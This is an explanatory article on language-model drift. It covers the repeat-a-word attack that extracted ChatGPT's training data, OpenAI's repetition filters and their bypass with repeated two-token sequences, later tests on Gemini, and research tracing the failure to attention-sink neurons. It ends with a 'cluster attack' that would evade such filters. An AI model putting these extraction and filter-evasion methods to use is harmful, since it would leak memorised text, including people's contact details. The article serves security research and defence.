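# Why aligned language models drift from their prompts, and whether patching one attack stops others

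## How a model generates text, and what it means for a patch to generalise

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Companies such as OpenAI train these models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and researchers call the result an aligned model. Aligned models usually follow the prompt, but sometimes they stop following it partway through. A model told to repeat one word can break off and recite passages from its training data. A model can also continue a harmful answer that it would have refused to begin, or, after a long conversation, lose the role its operator gave it. Drift is any such departure from the prompt's instructions during generation, whether sudden or gradual.

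Developers tend to patch a known failure by adding a filter, training the model further, or editing the network itself. Whether the patch helps prevent the next failure depends on what caused the first one, and the possible causes lie in how these models generate text.

### Tokens and probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so every token gets a positive probability and the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, give an example with a vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks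 for", scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

To generate text, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. If the prompt is "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and the model produces "Charles", it predicts the next token from text that now includes "Charles", and "Darwin" becomes very likely. Each prediction depends on both the prompt and every token generated so far. A few hundred tokens into an answer, most of that text is the model's own output.

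During pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text rather than from its own earlier predictions. This practice is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, it continues from its own output, which can lead it into text that its training data never contained. Pretraining did not teach it how to recover from this.

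How sure the model is at a given step matters for several explanations of drift, and the usual measure is entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. The four-word distribution above has an entropy of about 1.75 bits, close to the 2-bit maximum for four equally likely words. Operators can reduce the entropy by lowering the temperature, a setting that divides every score before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95 and "the" has 0.05, and the entropy falls to about 0.29 bits.

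### Attention

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual depth as 12 to 96 layers or more. For each token, the network passes a vector of numbers up through the stack, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds something to it. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation. Most of the computation in a layer handles one token at a time. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens, so an instruction at the top of a conversation can affect a word produced much later.

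The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The model computes three vectors from each token's activation, called the query, key and value, which are rows of the matrices Q, K and V. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of that token and of each earlier one, which gives a score for how much each token should contribute to the output. It divides the scores by the square root of d<sub>k</sub>, the length of the key vectors, because very large scores make the softmax's gradients so small that training has little effect. The softmax converts the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A layer runs many of these calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned way of producing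 queries, keys and values.

The softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. A longer text also splits that fixed total among more tokens. If all scores were equal, a 20-token instruction would receive a fifth of the weight in a text of 100 tokens and a hundredth in a text of 2,000. Real scores are far from equal, and a trained head can pick out a single token among thousands, but a longer text contains more tokens that can draw weight away from that token.

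### From base model to aligned model

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, treats a request as more text to continue. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, repeat an early example in which a GPT model was told to translate "The small dog" into French and replied that the small dog crossed the road. A strong base model does something similar at greater length. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia, like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

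Developers train a pretrained model further in stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it to predict the next token, now on instructions paired with good answers. This costs a small fraction of what pretraining did. In the next stage, preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning corrects single tokens, while preference training is based on whole responses. Many developers now add more reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

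Aligned models also take their input in a fixed layout. The software joins the system prompt (the operator's instructions on role and rules), the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one text, with markers showing whose turn it is. The model answers by continuing the text after the last marker. The basic operation is the same as in pretraining, and only the probabilities have changed.

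Preference training, moreover, commonly includes a term that keeps those probabilities from changing much. The term is a KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose that, after a harmful request, a base model gives probability 0.5 to a first token that opens a refusal and 0.5 to one that opens a helpful answer. Suppose the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is then 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical. Swapping the two models gives about 0.74 bits, so the order matters.

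*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) subtracted a multiple of this quantity from the reward, to stop the tuned model from moving too far from the original. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the penalty at every token and measured the distance from the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The penalty was meant to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. InstructGPT's final recipe also mixed in ordinary pretraining updates. Both measures pull the model back towards what it was before. The penalty limits the total distance over an answer but does not fix where in the answer that distance falls.

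*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) measured how much of the base model remains after alignment. The study took answers from the aligned version of Llama 2 and checked, at each position, how the base version ranked the token that the aligned one had chosen. The base model's first choice matched in 77.7% of positions, and the chosen token was among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens that changed were mostly stylistic, the connecting phrases of a polite answer, while tokens carrying factual content mostly stayed the same. *Nudging* (2024) ran a similar comparison on three families of models and found that the base and aligned versions disagree more where the base model is less certain, meaning that its probability is spread over more tokens. The pattern reappears in *The Imitation Game* (2026), a study of training for mathematics and reasoning rather than safety, where reinforcement learning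 changed the base model's token choices much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

The Llama figures probably overstate how similar the base and aligned models are. At every position the base model received the aligned model's answer up to that point, so it was continuing a text that was already helpful and on topic. If it had written the whole answer itself, it would have drifted off topic like the base model in Lambert's example. The figures do support the narrower claim that a base model mostly continues a well-behaved opening in the same way. Presumably it continues a badly behaved opening just as readily.

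*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) provides a different sort of evidence, from memorised text. The researchers recovered more than ten thousand passages of training data from ChatGPT by getting it to repeat a word. They then gave the same chat model the 1,000 longest passages, each without its last 50 tokens, and let it continue. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, while a sibling model tuned to follow instructions but not to converse completed 75%. The chat model had already produced every one of these passages under attack, so it had not lost the text despite its low completion rate. Nasr and colleagues infer that the model memorised the passages during pretraining and that fine-tuning removed little of them, because pretraining often lasts orders of magnitude longer. OpenAI has not published how it trained either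 model, so this explanation, though natural, is a conjecture.

### Exploits and vulnerabilities

When the same team announced the attack in November 2023, they borrowed a distinction from software security between a vulnerability, which is a flaw an attacker could use, and an exploit, which is one particular way of using it.

Their example was a website that, like many, stores its records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If the website's program carelessly builds each command by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a template, a visitor who types a command where the form expects a name can delete a table of records. The owner might install a firewall that discards any input containing the phrase for deleting a table. That stops this exploit, but the program still pastes input into commands, so a visitor can do the same damage in other ways.

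The team argued that the repeated-word prompt was an exploit of two underlying vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. The model had memorised a good deal of its training data, and it could diverge, meaning it could stop repeating the word and produce unrelated text. A filter for repetitive prompts would fix neither vulnerability. The team also predicted that quite different exploits could take advantage of the same vulnerabilities, but this had not yet been shown in 2023.

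SQL injection has a cure, the parameterised query, which sends the database the command and the visitor's input separately so that it can never execute the input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because instructions and data arrive in one stream and the model only predicts the next token. He also warns against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request without limit. His argument is convincing for prompt injection, in which text from an outsider ends up acting as an instruction, but it doesn't show that every flaw behind drift is beyond repair. A breakdown under long repetition, for instance, might have a specific cause inside the network that somebody can find and remove.

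### Three things "the patch generalises" can mean

It is hard to assess a claim that a patch generalises without knowing what it should generalise to. It might generalise to other wordings, as when a firewall catches the table-deleting phrase in any mixture of capitals and spaces, or a filter recognises a forbidden request that has been paraphrased.

A patch may instead generalise across attacks on the same mechanism. Parameterised queries, for example, protect a database from every attack that hides a command in the input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, because all of them rely on the input being pasted into the query. They do not stop a thief who has the administrator's password.

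To stop the thief as well, a defence has to generalise across mechanisms. Defences that do this usually block the harmful outcome, whatever route the attacker takes. If the website's account has no permission to delete tables, an attacker who gains control of it can't delete them, however they got in. David C recommends the same approach for language models, with fixed limits on what the surrounding system can do. Another attempt is to have a separate program check the model's answers before anyone receives them.

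Researchers seldom state which of these they have tested. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output, and it applies only to the set of attacks tested. If a patch lowers the rate from 60% to 1% on a thousand paraphrases of one prompt, that is good evidence that the patch generalises across wordings but almost no evidence that it generalises more widely. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

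Testing whether a patch generalises in the wider senses requires some idea of how attacks work, because attacks that look different can depend on the same flaw, and a single attack can depend on two. The attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data relied on both divergence and memorisation. A patch that stopped the model from ever diverging would block every attack that works through divergence, but the memorised text would still be in the network, and a different kind of attack might extract it.

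## The repeat-a-word attack on ChatGPT and its patches

OpenAI's response to the attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT is probably the best-documented case of a company patching this kind of failure. OpenAI began filtering prompts to its models in late 2023 and widened the filter in January 2024, after engineers at another company found a way around it.

### An accidental discovery

On 11 July 2023, while working on an unrelated paper, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed that when ChatGPT was told to say one word over and over, it did so several hundred times and then produced other text, most of it nonsense. Nasr and his co-authors did not understand the significance of this output until 31 July, when they compared it with The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and found long stretches that matched word for word.

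Nasr and colleagues mention several independent researchers who ran into the behaviour in early August without realising that the model was reproducing its training data. Before that, in April 2023, a security review at Dropbox had found that long runs of repeated characters in a prompt could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions, as *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes. By October, Dropbox's engineers had traced the effect to repeated tokens. In one test they placed thousands of copies of a token between two questions, and GPT-3.5 skipped the first question and repeated a single odd sentence until it reached its length limit. At the time, the engineers took such replies for hallucinations.

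Nasr's team sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and gave the company 90 days to deal with the problem, the usual period in software security. They published on 28 November.

### How the team recognised training data

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues could not look passages up in it. Earlier researchers had the same problem with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and confirmed only about 600 memorised passages by searching for its outputs on Google by hand. Nasr and colleagues automated the search, using about nine terabytes of text merged from four of the largest public training collections, including The Pile, as a stand-in for OpenAI's data.

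To search the collection, the researchers built a suffix array, a list of every position in the text sorted alphabetically by what follows it. Each search checks the middle of the list, determines which half could contain the passage, and repeats the process in that half, so doubling the size of the collection adds only one step. The index filled 45 terabytes, and building it and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine.

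A match has to be fairly long to prove anything, since two people can easily write the same ten words. To set a minimum length, the team looked for text shared between one of the collections and news articles written after it was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. They doubled this and counted only verbatim matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. They also excluded low-entropy matches, such as runs of blank space or lists of numbers, which can match by chance at any length.

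This method undercounts, because the collection covers only part of the web. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 nearly word for word on web pages, compared with 70 found using the collection.

### What the attack recovered

About 200 dollars' worth of queries yielded over 10,000 distinct passages. A later version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), puts the count at 27,171, or less than a cent each. More than 93% of the passages turned up only once, so repeats of a few popular texts cannot account for the total. The longest passage, from a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters. The team also found whole poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code, an abstract from a *Nature* paper and people's contact details. They checked 15,000 outputs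 for personal information and found memorised examples in 16.9% of them.

The team measured the leak rate as the share of generated tokens that belong to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens. ChatGPT's rate was 0.02% under a standard extraction test and roughly 3% under the attack, about 150 times higher. The rate under the attack was also about three times the standard-test rate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, ChatGPT's non-conversational counterpart.

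The most effective words to repeat produced over 100 times as much memorised text as the least effective. Some words set off divergence less often, and some led to less memorised text even when the model did diverge. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis by one of the co-authors, reports that ChatGPT eventually diverged almost every time, but only a fraction of those outputs contained training data.

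It is hard to say how much more an attacker with more money could have extracted. A statistical estimate, based on how often the same passages came up again, gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. The researchers distrusted it because the same estimate for GPT-Neo, an open model, had stabilized only with a sample more than 1,000 times larger. They preferred a figure of hundreds of millions of sequences, around a gigabyte of text. To get it, they assumed that new passages would keep appearing in ChatGPT's output at the same rate as in GPT-Neo's, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

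An attacker without the nine-terabyte index would still have some way to pick out the real passages. The team scored outputs by comparing how predictable the text was to a language model with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Memorised text tends to be very predictable to the model but not repetitive enough to compress well. Over 30% of the outputs with the best scores were on the web, so an attacker using this method would also get a good deal of invented text.

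### Why the standard tests missed it

The usual extraction test gives a model a few random words from the web and counts how much of the continuation is copied. That suits a base model, but a chat model starts a fresh reply instead of continuing the user's words. Nasr and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking ChatGPT to write out a five-token snippet and continue from there. In one example, it repeated the snippet and then offered to help.

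The 0.02% figure comes from 50 million tokens generated this way. OPT-1.3B, a small and fairly weak open model, scored 0.031%. By this test ChatGPT was the most private model in the study, but under the word-repetition attack it was the least private.

Another common test gives the model the opening of a document known to be in its training data and checks whether it completes the text exactly. The team call text that passes this test *discoverable*, and text that an attacker can obtain without already having the training data *extractable*. The discoverable share is normally a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get. This did not hold for ChatGPT, which completed only 3.5% of the leaked passages when the team tested it this way. An auditor with a full copy of the training data would have found very little by this method, unless OpenAI had also provided the base model.

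Nasr and colleagues concluded that developers should test the base model, the aligned model and the finished product. OpenAI has described privacy testing for GPT-4, and they suspect that OpenAI tested gpt-3.5-turbo too, though it never published an account of that model's development.

Ordinary use had not exposed the leak either. About 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and as far as the team knew, nobody had noticed how often it could emit training data. Few people ask a chatbot to repeat a word endlessly, and those who did had no easy way to tell whether a passage was copied or invented.

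### A filter for single tokens

In the 2023 paper, Nasr and colleagues found that the attack worked only with words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, which seems to have shaped OpenAI's first patch. Given a word of more than one token, ChatGPT either went on repeating it or replied that the task was pointless, and never broke off into other text. They measured the difference on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose probabilities they could see. After about 250 repeats of a single token, the probability of another repeat fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. They could not explain this, but suspected that a long run of one token resembles the marker for the start of a new document.

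Around the time the paper came out, OpenAI began to reject prompts that contained many repeats of a single token. The company made no public statement at first, so what is known about the patch comes from people who encountered it. The technology news site 404 Media tried the attack on ChatGPT, got a refusal, and reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* that the chatbot was flagging such requests as a breach of OpenAI's rules. According to CPO Magazine, some other journalists got output that differed from the researchers', while others found that the model behaved normally.

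The Dropbox engineers found the gap in January 2024. They filled a prompt with thousands of copies of a two-token sequence, and the filter let it through. GPT-3.5 answered with text from the manual of a software tool, and GPT-4 answered with a passage from the Book of Genesis. The engineers had found the first sequence by chance during internal testing, and they wrote a program to look for more.

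Breitenbach and Wood's evidence that this was memorised text is thinner than the evidence in the 2023 paper. In the software manual, the stretches that matched exactly were 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens long, all below the 50-token standard. But two of them exceed 25 tokens, which Nasr and colleagues had found to be the limit for coincidental matches in news articles, and all four come from the same page, so chance is a poor explanation. The GPT-4 evidence is weaker. The Bible passage was close to a 2016 edition of one English translation but didn't match it exactly, and it did not appear on every attempt. The Bible is also on so many websites that reciting it reveals nothing private. However, Breitenbach and Wood could not get the same wording by asking GPT-4 for the verse directly. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that their own single-word attack had not worked on GPT-4 at all. The Dropbox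 tests are good evidence that the filter could be bypassed, but they don't show how much data could have leaked.

The Dropbox results also appear to contradict the 2023 finding that longer words never cause divergence. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT did most of the repeating itself in the original attack, while the Dropbox engineers put thousands of copies in the prompt. When they asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase itself, it was still repeating it after more than 10,700 tokens, when the connection timed out, which agrees with the 2023 result. A prompt filter therefore needed to cover sequences that disrupt the model only when the user repeats them in the prompt.

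The single-token filter generalised across wordings. As far as Breitenbach and Wood could tell, it would catch any of the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, including thousands that nobody had tried. But it did not generalise to other attacks on the same mechanism. It failed when attackers repeated two tokens instead of one, which is about the smallest variation possible and required no new insight into why models diverge.

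### The wider filter

Dropbox reported the gap to OpenAI on 24 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed it as a vulnerability, and by 29 January its models were rejecting the two-token prompts as well. OpenAI also set a time limit on very long requests. Dropbox's engineers had warned that a short prompt could tie up a server for many minutes, but OpenAI did not confirm that as a bug.

OpenAI has not said exactly which prompts the wider filter blocks, but developers who triggered it by accident have provided a few clues. In *Repetitive prompt error 400*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer tested different phrases to find the limit. Repeating a phrase of two or three tokens a couple of hundred times produced an error message. A longer phrase was accepted even with many more repeats, and GPT-3.5 answered sensibly, remarking on the number of greetings. The filter therefore seems to have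 blocked only short phrases, but getting a longer one past it did not make the model diverge in this one informal test.

Posts on the same forum describe the filter blocking ordinary users. The developer who started that thread was only extracting information from web pages. In *openAI API Error*, another was summarising transcripts made by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, which can repeat the same syllables when the sound is poor. A third had documents with long stretches of blank space. The model's own replies could also trigger the filter. A user in *Issue with Error 400 "Repetitive Patterns" Triggered by Message History* points out that if ChatGPT writes 200 copies of a word on request, its reply becomes part of the conversation, and the filter then blocks whatever the user sends next. These anecdotes don't establish an error rate, but harmless text is often repetitive, so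 every extension of such a filter is likely to block more of it.

The wider filter covered slightly more attacks on the same mechanism, extending from repeated single tokens to repeated short sequences. It still worked by recognising a pattern in the prompt, and it left the model as liable to diverge as before. It is unclear whether other kinds of prompt would have made the same models diverge, since nobody seems to have published a systematic test.

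The filter gave no protection against attacks that worked by a different mechanism. In another attack, described in the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers used OpenAI's service for customising models to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of their chatbot behaviour. Both models then produced memorised text when given ordinary snippets from Wikipedia, which contain no repetition for a filter to catch.

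### Divergence in later models

Nasr and colleagues accepted in 2025 that OpenAI had patched their particular attack, but maintained that the general problem of divergence remained. All 12 open models they tested diverged, though at very different rates, and hardly any of the resulting text was memorised. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, diverged into training data in less than 0.14% of cases, and two smaller models did so in less than 0.05%.

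The team also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did not exist when they first published. Of 3,750 outputs, 44% diverged, and 0.35% of the tokens in those divergent outputs were copied verbatim from training data. The copied text came from 23 documents. The total cost was $113, or nearly $5 per document, several hundred times the cost of a passage from ChatGPT.

Google has since repeated the test on its own newer models. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes 3,750 prompts, divided evenly among 125 single-token characters. The smaller Gemini 2.0 models diverged about 69% of the time and the Gemini 2.5 family about 59%. When a model didn't diverge, it had often refused or misunderstood the task. Only about 0.2% of the text from successful attacks was memorised, and much of that was boilerplate code or standard web content. Google can compare outputs with its training data, so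 it should not miss memorised text because of gaps in the index, as an outsider might.

The two vulnerabilities behind the ChatGPT attack therefore don't always increase together. Google's later models diverge more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but they leak less training data when they do. This may be because they memorise less. Google took more than 700,000 documents from its training data, gave the models 50 tokens of each and checked whether they produced the next 50. The Gemini 2 models reproduced them much less often than earlier Google models did. But ChatGPT passed this kind of test despite having memorised a great deal of text, so alignment could be hiding memorisation in the Gemini 2 models too.

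There is much less evidence about OpenAI's recent models. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) found divergence in Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in GPT-5-mini, and included no attempt to extract training data from either. GPT-5-mini's resistance might come from its training or from some safeguard around it, and one comparison isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. No developer seems to have published divergence rates for a model released in 2026.

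Attackers could still extract memorised text two years after the original disclosure. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025 and concluded that extraction of copyrighted training data remained a risk despite the safeguards in the models and in the systems around them. Some models resisted more than others. GPT-4.1 took far more attempts, in one case about 20 times as many, and eventually refused to continue.

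## Why long repetition breaks the model's attention

Nasr and colleagues could not look inside ChatGPT to test their guess that a long run of one token resembles the marker for the start of a new document. But anyone can download and examine an open model such as Meta's LLaMA. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined four open models and traced the failure to one or two neurons in an early layer of each. The guess was close to the truth, at least in those models, because a long run of one token sets off the same process that transformers normally apply to the first token of a text.

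### The first token as an attention sink

Transformers give the first token of a text far more attention than its content warrants. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which introduced the term, measured attention in 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In every layer except the bottom two, the last token gave a large share of its attention to the first, often more than half. In most models, the first token is a marker that opens every text, so it carries no information about the text that follows.

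The usual explanation is that the softmax forces each head to put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes how models learn to work around this in training. A head with nothing useful to attend to puts its weight on a sink token. Because that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the current token's activation.

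Models come to depend on their sinks. To save memory, some programs keep only the most recent part of a long text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that when the first few tokens dropped out, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four initial tokens brought it back down.

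Yona and colleagues showed how LLaMA-2 turns the first token into a sink. In the first layer's attention heads, a token's query and key are nearly at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero and the token tends to put its weight on other tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it must put all its weight on itself. Its attention output contains only its own value vector, while the output for a later token mixes in values from others. The first layer therefore marks a token that has attended only to itself. In ordinary text this is nearly always the first token, so the layer can mark it without measuring position directly.

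Neurons can easily detect this mark. A neuron here is a unit in the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. When it detects a particular pattern in a token's activation, it adds a fixed vector to that activation. After the first attention layer, the activations of first tokens and later tokens fall into two separate regions, and Yona and colleagues found a single neuron in LLaMA-2 that distinguishes them perfectly. In the next layer, two other neurons, which they call sink neurons, respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the first token's activation. Later layers then attend heavily to that token.

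Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* why a large activation attracts attention. Before each attention step, the network rescales every activation to the same length. If a few numbers in an activation are in the thousands, this rescaling shrinks the others to almost nothing. Tokens with such activations therefore enter the attention step as nearly the same vector, whatever words they stand for, and an attention head can learn queries that always match it.

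Sun and colleagues also found the inflation in the second layer of Llama 2 7B, which agrees with Yona and colleagues' location for the sink neurons. For each number that becomes very large, they approximate the layer's output as

$$\text{output} \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where h is the token's rescaled activation, s is a direction that training has fixed, and λ is a large constant. Because of the square, a token that aligns with s twice as well gets four times the output, while a token that barely aligns with s gets almost none. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models. Over 98% of them became inflated in first position but rarely did so anywhere else, so the effect depends on a token's position much more than on its meaning.

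### How a long run passes for a first token

The models in these experiments represent position by rotating each token's query and key vectors, a method called rotary position embedding. The rotation changes the attention weights between tokens but not the value vectors, so every copy of a word has the same value vector in the first layer.

Suppose that 10 prompt tokens come before 990 copies of one word, and that all the attention scores are equal. The last copy then gives 1% of its attention to the prompt and 99% to the copies, including itself. The copies all have the same value vector, so that vector makes up 99% of the last copy's attention output. If the word were the first token, it could attend only to itself, and the figure would be 100%. The first layer's output is therefore almost the same in the two cases, and the difference shrinks as the number of copies grows.

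In real models the scores are not equal, and LLaMA-2's first layer gives higher scores to tokens that differ from the current one. Suppose each prompt token scores 3 points higher than each copy. Since e³ is about 20, a prompt token carries as much weight as about 20 copies, and the prompt keeps about 17% of the attention instead of 1%. Reducing its share to 1% would take nearly 20,000 copies. Higher scores for the prompt can delay the dilution but not prevent it, which is presumably why real models withstand hundreds or thousands of copies before they fail.

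Yona and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. Take a text made up of a fixed prompt followed by n copies of a word. As n grows without limit, the model's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of the same word standing alone. For a network with one layer, they prove that the difference between the two is at most proportional to

$$\frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

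where k is the number of prompt tokens, r is the length of the longest value vector, and δ depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. The factor e<sup>δ</sup> plays the same part as the 20 in the example. Only n changes as the run grows, so doubling the number of copies halves the bound. The result holds for any bounded method of representing position that acts only on queries and keys.

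The proof then extends this to deeper networks, one layer at a time. This part is less rigorous because it assumes that a layer's output for the last copy depends only on that copy's own activation. In fact, attention also draws on all the earlier tokens. The gap looks repairable, since nearly all of those tokens are copies that are converging too. It doesn't affect the explanation of false sinks, which needs only the first layer.

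The theorem builds on an earlier one by Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They compared a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. If information about position fades with distance, the two final representations become arbitrarily close as the text grows. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so beyond some length the model cannot distinguish the two texts. The paper calls this representational collapse. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference came close to the limit of precision after about 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations apart, because the tokens in the run were no longer all identical. The team also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero, and at a length of 300 it began to answer "one".

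Barbero and colleagues had shown that a model can lose count of a long run of one repeated word. Barbero also worked on the later paper by Yona and colleagues, whose theorem connects the problem to attention sinks by comparing the run with a single word at the start of a text. To check that the convergence happens at realistic lengths, Yona and colleagues compared the first attention layer's output in LLaMA-2 for a word on its own and for the same word after a short prefix and up to 500 repeats. The two outputs moved clearly closer together for all four words they tried.

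### Evidence from four models

If the account is right, the sink neurons should respond to repeated tokens as they do to the first token. Yona and colleagues showed that the activations of repeated tokens in LLaMA-2 grew with the number of repeats, until they were about as large as the opening marker's. In later layers, repeated tokens also received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

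To test whether the neurons caused this, the team ranked them by how much they added to the opening marker's activation, then set the outputs of the top-ranked neurons to zero (ablation). This shrank the activations of both the opening marker and the repeated tokens. Similar ablations worked in the other three models.

| Model | Training | Repeats needed to create a false sink | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
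| LLaMA-1 7B | Base model | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Base model | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Tuned to follow instructions | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | Tuned to follow instructions | 4,000 | 2 |

Llama-3 needed almost nine times as many repeats as LLaMA-1. Yona and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the theorem cannot predict it without a value of δ for each model. Two of the models in the table are base models, so the fault can exist before any safety training. The table also shows that instruction tuning does not necessarily remove it.

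The ablations are strong evidence that these neurons inflate the repeated tokens. The evidence that inflated tokens cause divergent text is weaker, because Yona and colleagues did not measure how often a model still diverges after its sink neurons are silenced. It is also not obvious why extra attention to a word would make the model stop repeating it. Sun and colleagues did not study repetition, but their results suggest an answer. If inflated tokens all enter attention as nearly the same vector, and their values contribute little, then a head that attends to hundreds of them gets very little information about which word to repeat.

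Some tokens do not fit this account. Yona and colleagues found several words in LLaMA-2 that never became sinks, however often the team repeated them in their tests. According to the theorem, a long enough run of a word should look like the same word in first position. Sun and colleagues found that 99.65% of Llama 2 7B's vocabulary becomes inflated in that position, and the exceptions were mainly rare characters from less common scripts, not ordinary English words. The resistant words may need longer runs than the team tried, but Yona and colleagues suspect other factors are involved.

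Two other studies support the first part of the account, the confusion over which token comes first. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) gave models texts made of a single repeated token, with no prompt before it. In Mistral 7B, LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B, every copy had an inflated activation and the first token was no longer a sink. GPT-2 kept its first-token sink. It represents position by adding a different learned vector to each token before the first layer, so its copies do not have identical values. This is good evidence for the account, because the later theorem does not apply to a model whose copies differ in this way.

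*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) repeated the experiment on five models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-7B. Its score for the first-token sink was 0.000 in all five when every token was the same. Adding one different token raised the score to 0.68–0.80 in Llama 2 7B and 0.42–0.55 in Qwen2-7B. The study attributes sinks to whether a token's representation mixes in values from other tokens, which is similar to what Yona and colleagues found in LLaMA-2's first layer. It argues that rotary position embedding (RoPE) is not the cause. The 2024 study supports this, because it proved that the first-token sink also disappears on repeated tokens in models with no position encoding. Replacing RoPE with another relative method would therefore probably not fix the problem.

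### Similar tokens can trigger the same fault

If the first layer marks a token because its heads have nothing different to attend to, exact repetition may not be necessary. Yona and colleagues found that, for many tokens in LLaMA-2, the output of a single first-layer head was enough to produce the mark. The head varied from token to token, so the vocabulary fell into groups according to which head produced the mark. Tokens in the same group need not have related meanings.

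The head normally attends to tokens from outside the group. When a text contains only members of the group, the head attends to them instead and marks each one as if it were a first token. In one two-token example, the activations after the second layer had lengths of 18.4 and 16.5, and in another they had lengths of 19.0 and 14.3. The first token of any text has an inflated activation, so the second number in each pair is better evidence of this marking. Yona and colleagues report that the activations of ordinary tokens are far shorter at this layer.

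The resulting exploit is called a cluster attack. It would get past filters like OpenAI's, because a text drawn from one group need not repeat anything. A filter could look for words from the same group, but its designers would have to identify the groups for each model. In LLaMA-2, the groups contain many everyday words, so blocking texts with too many of them would risk rejecting harmless texts.

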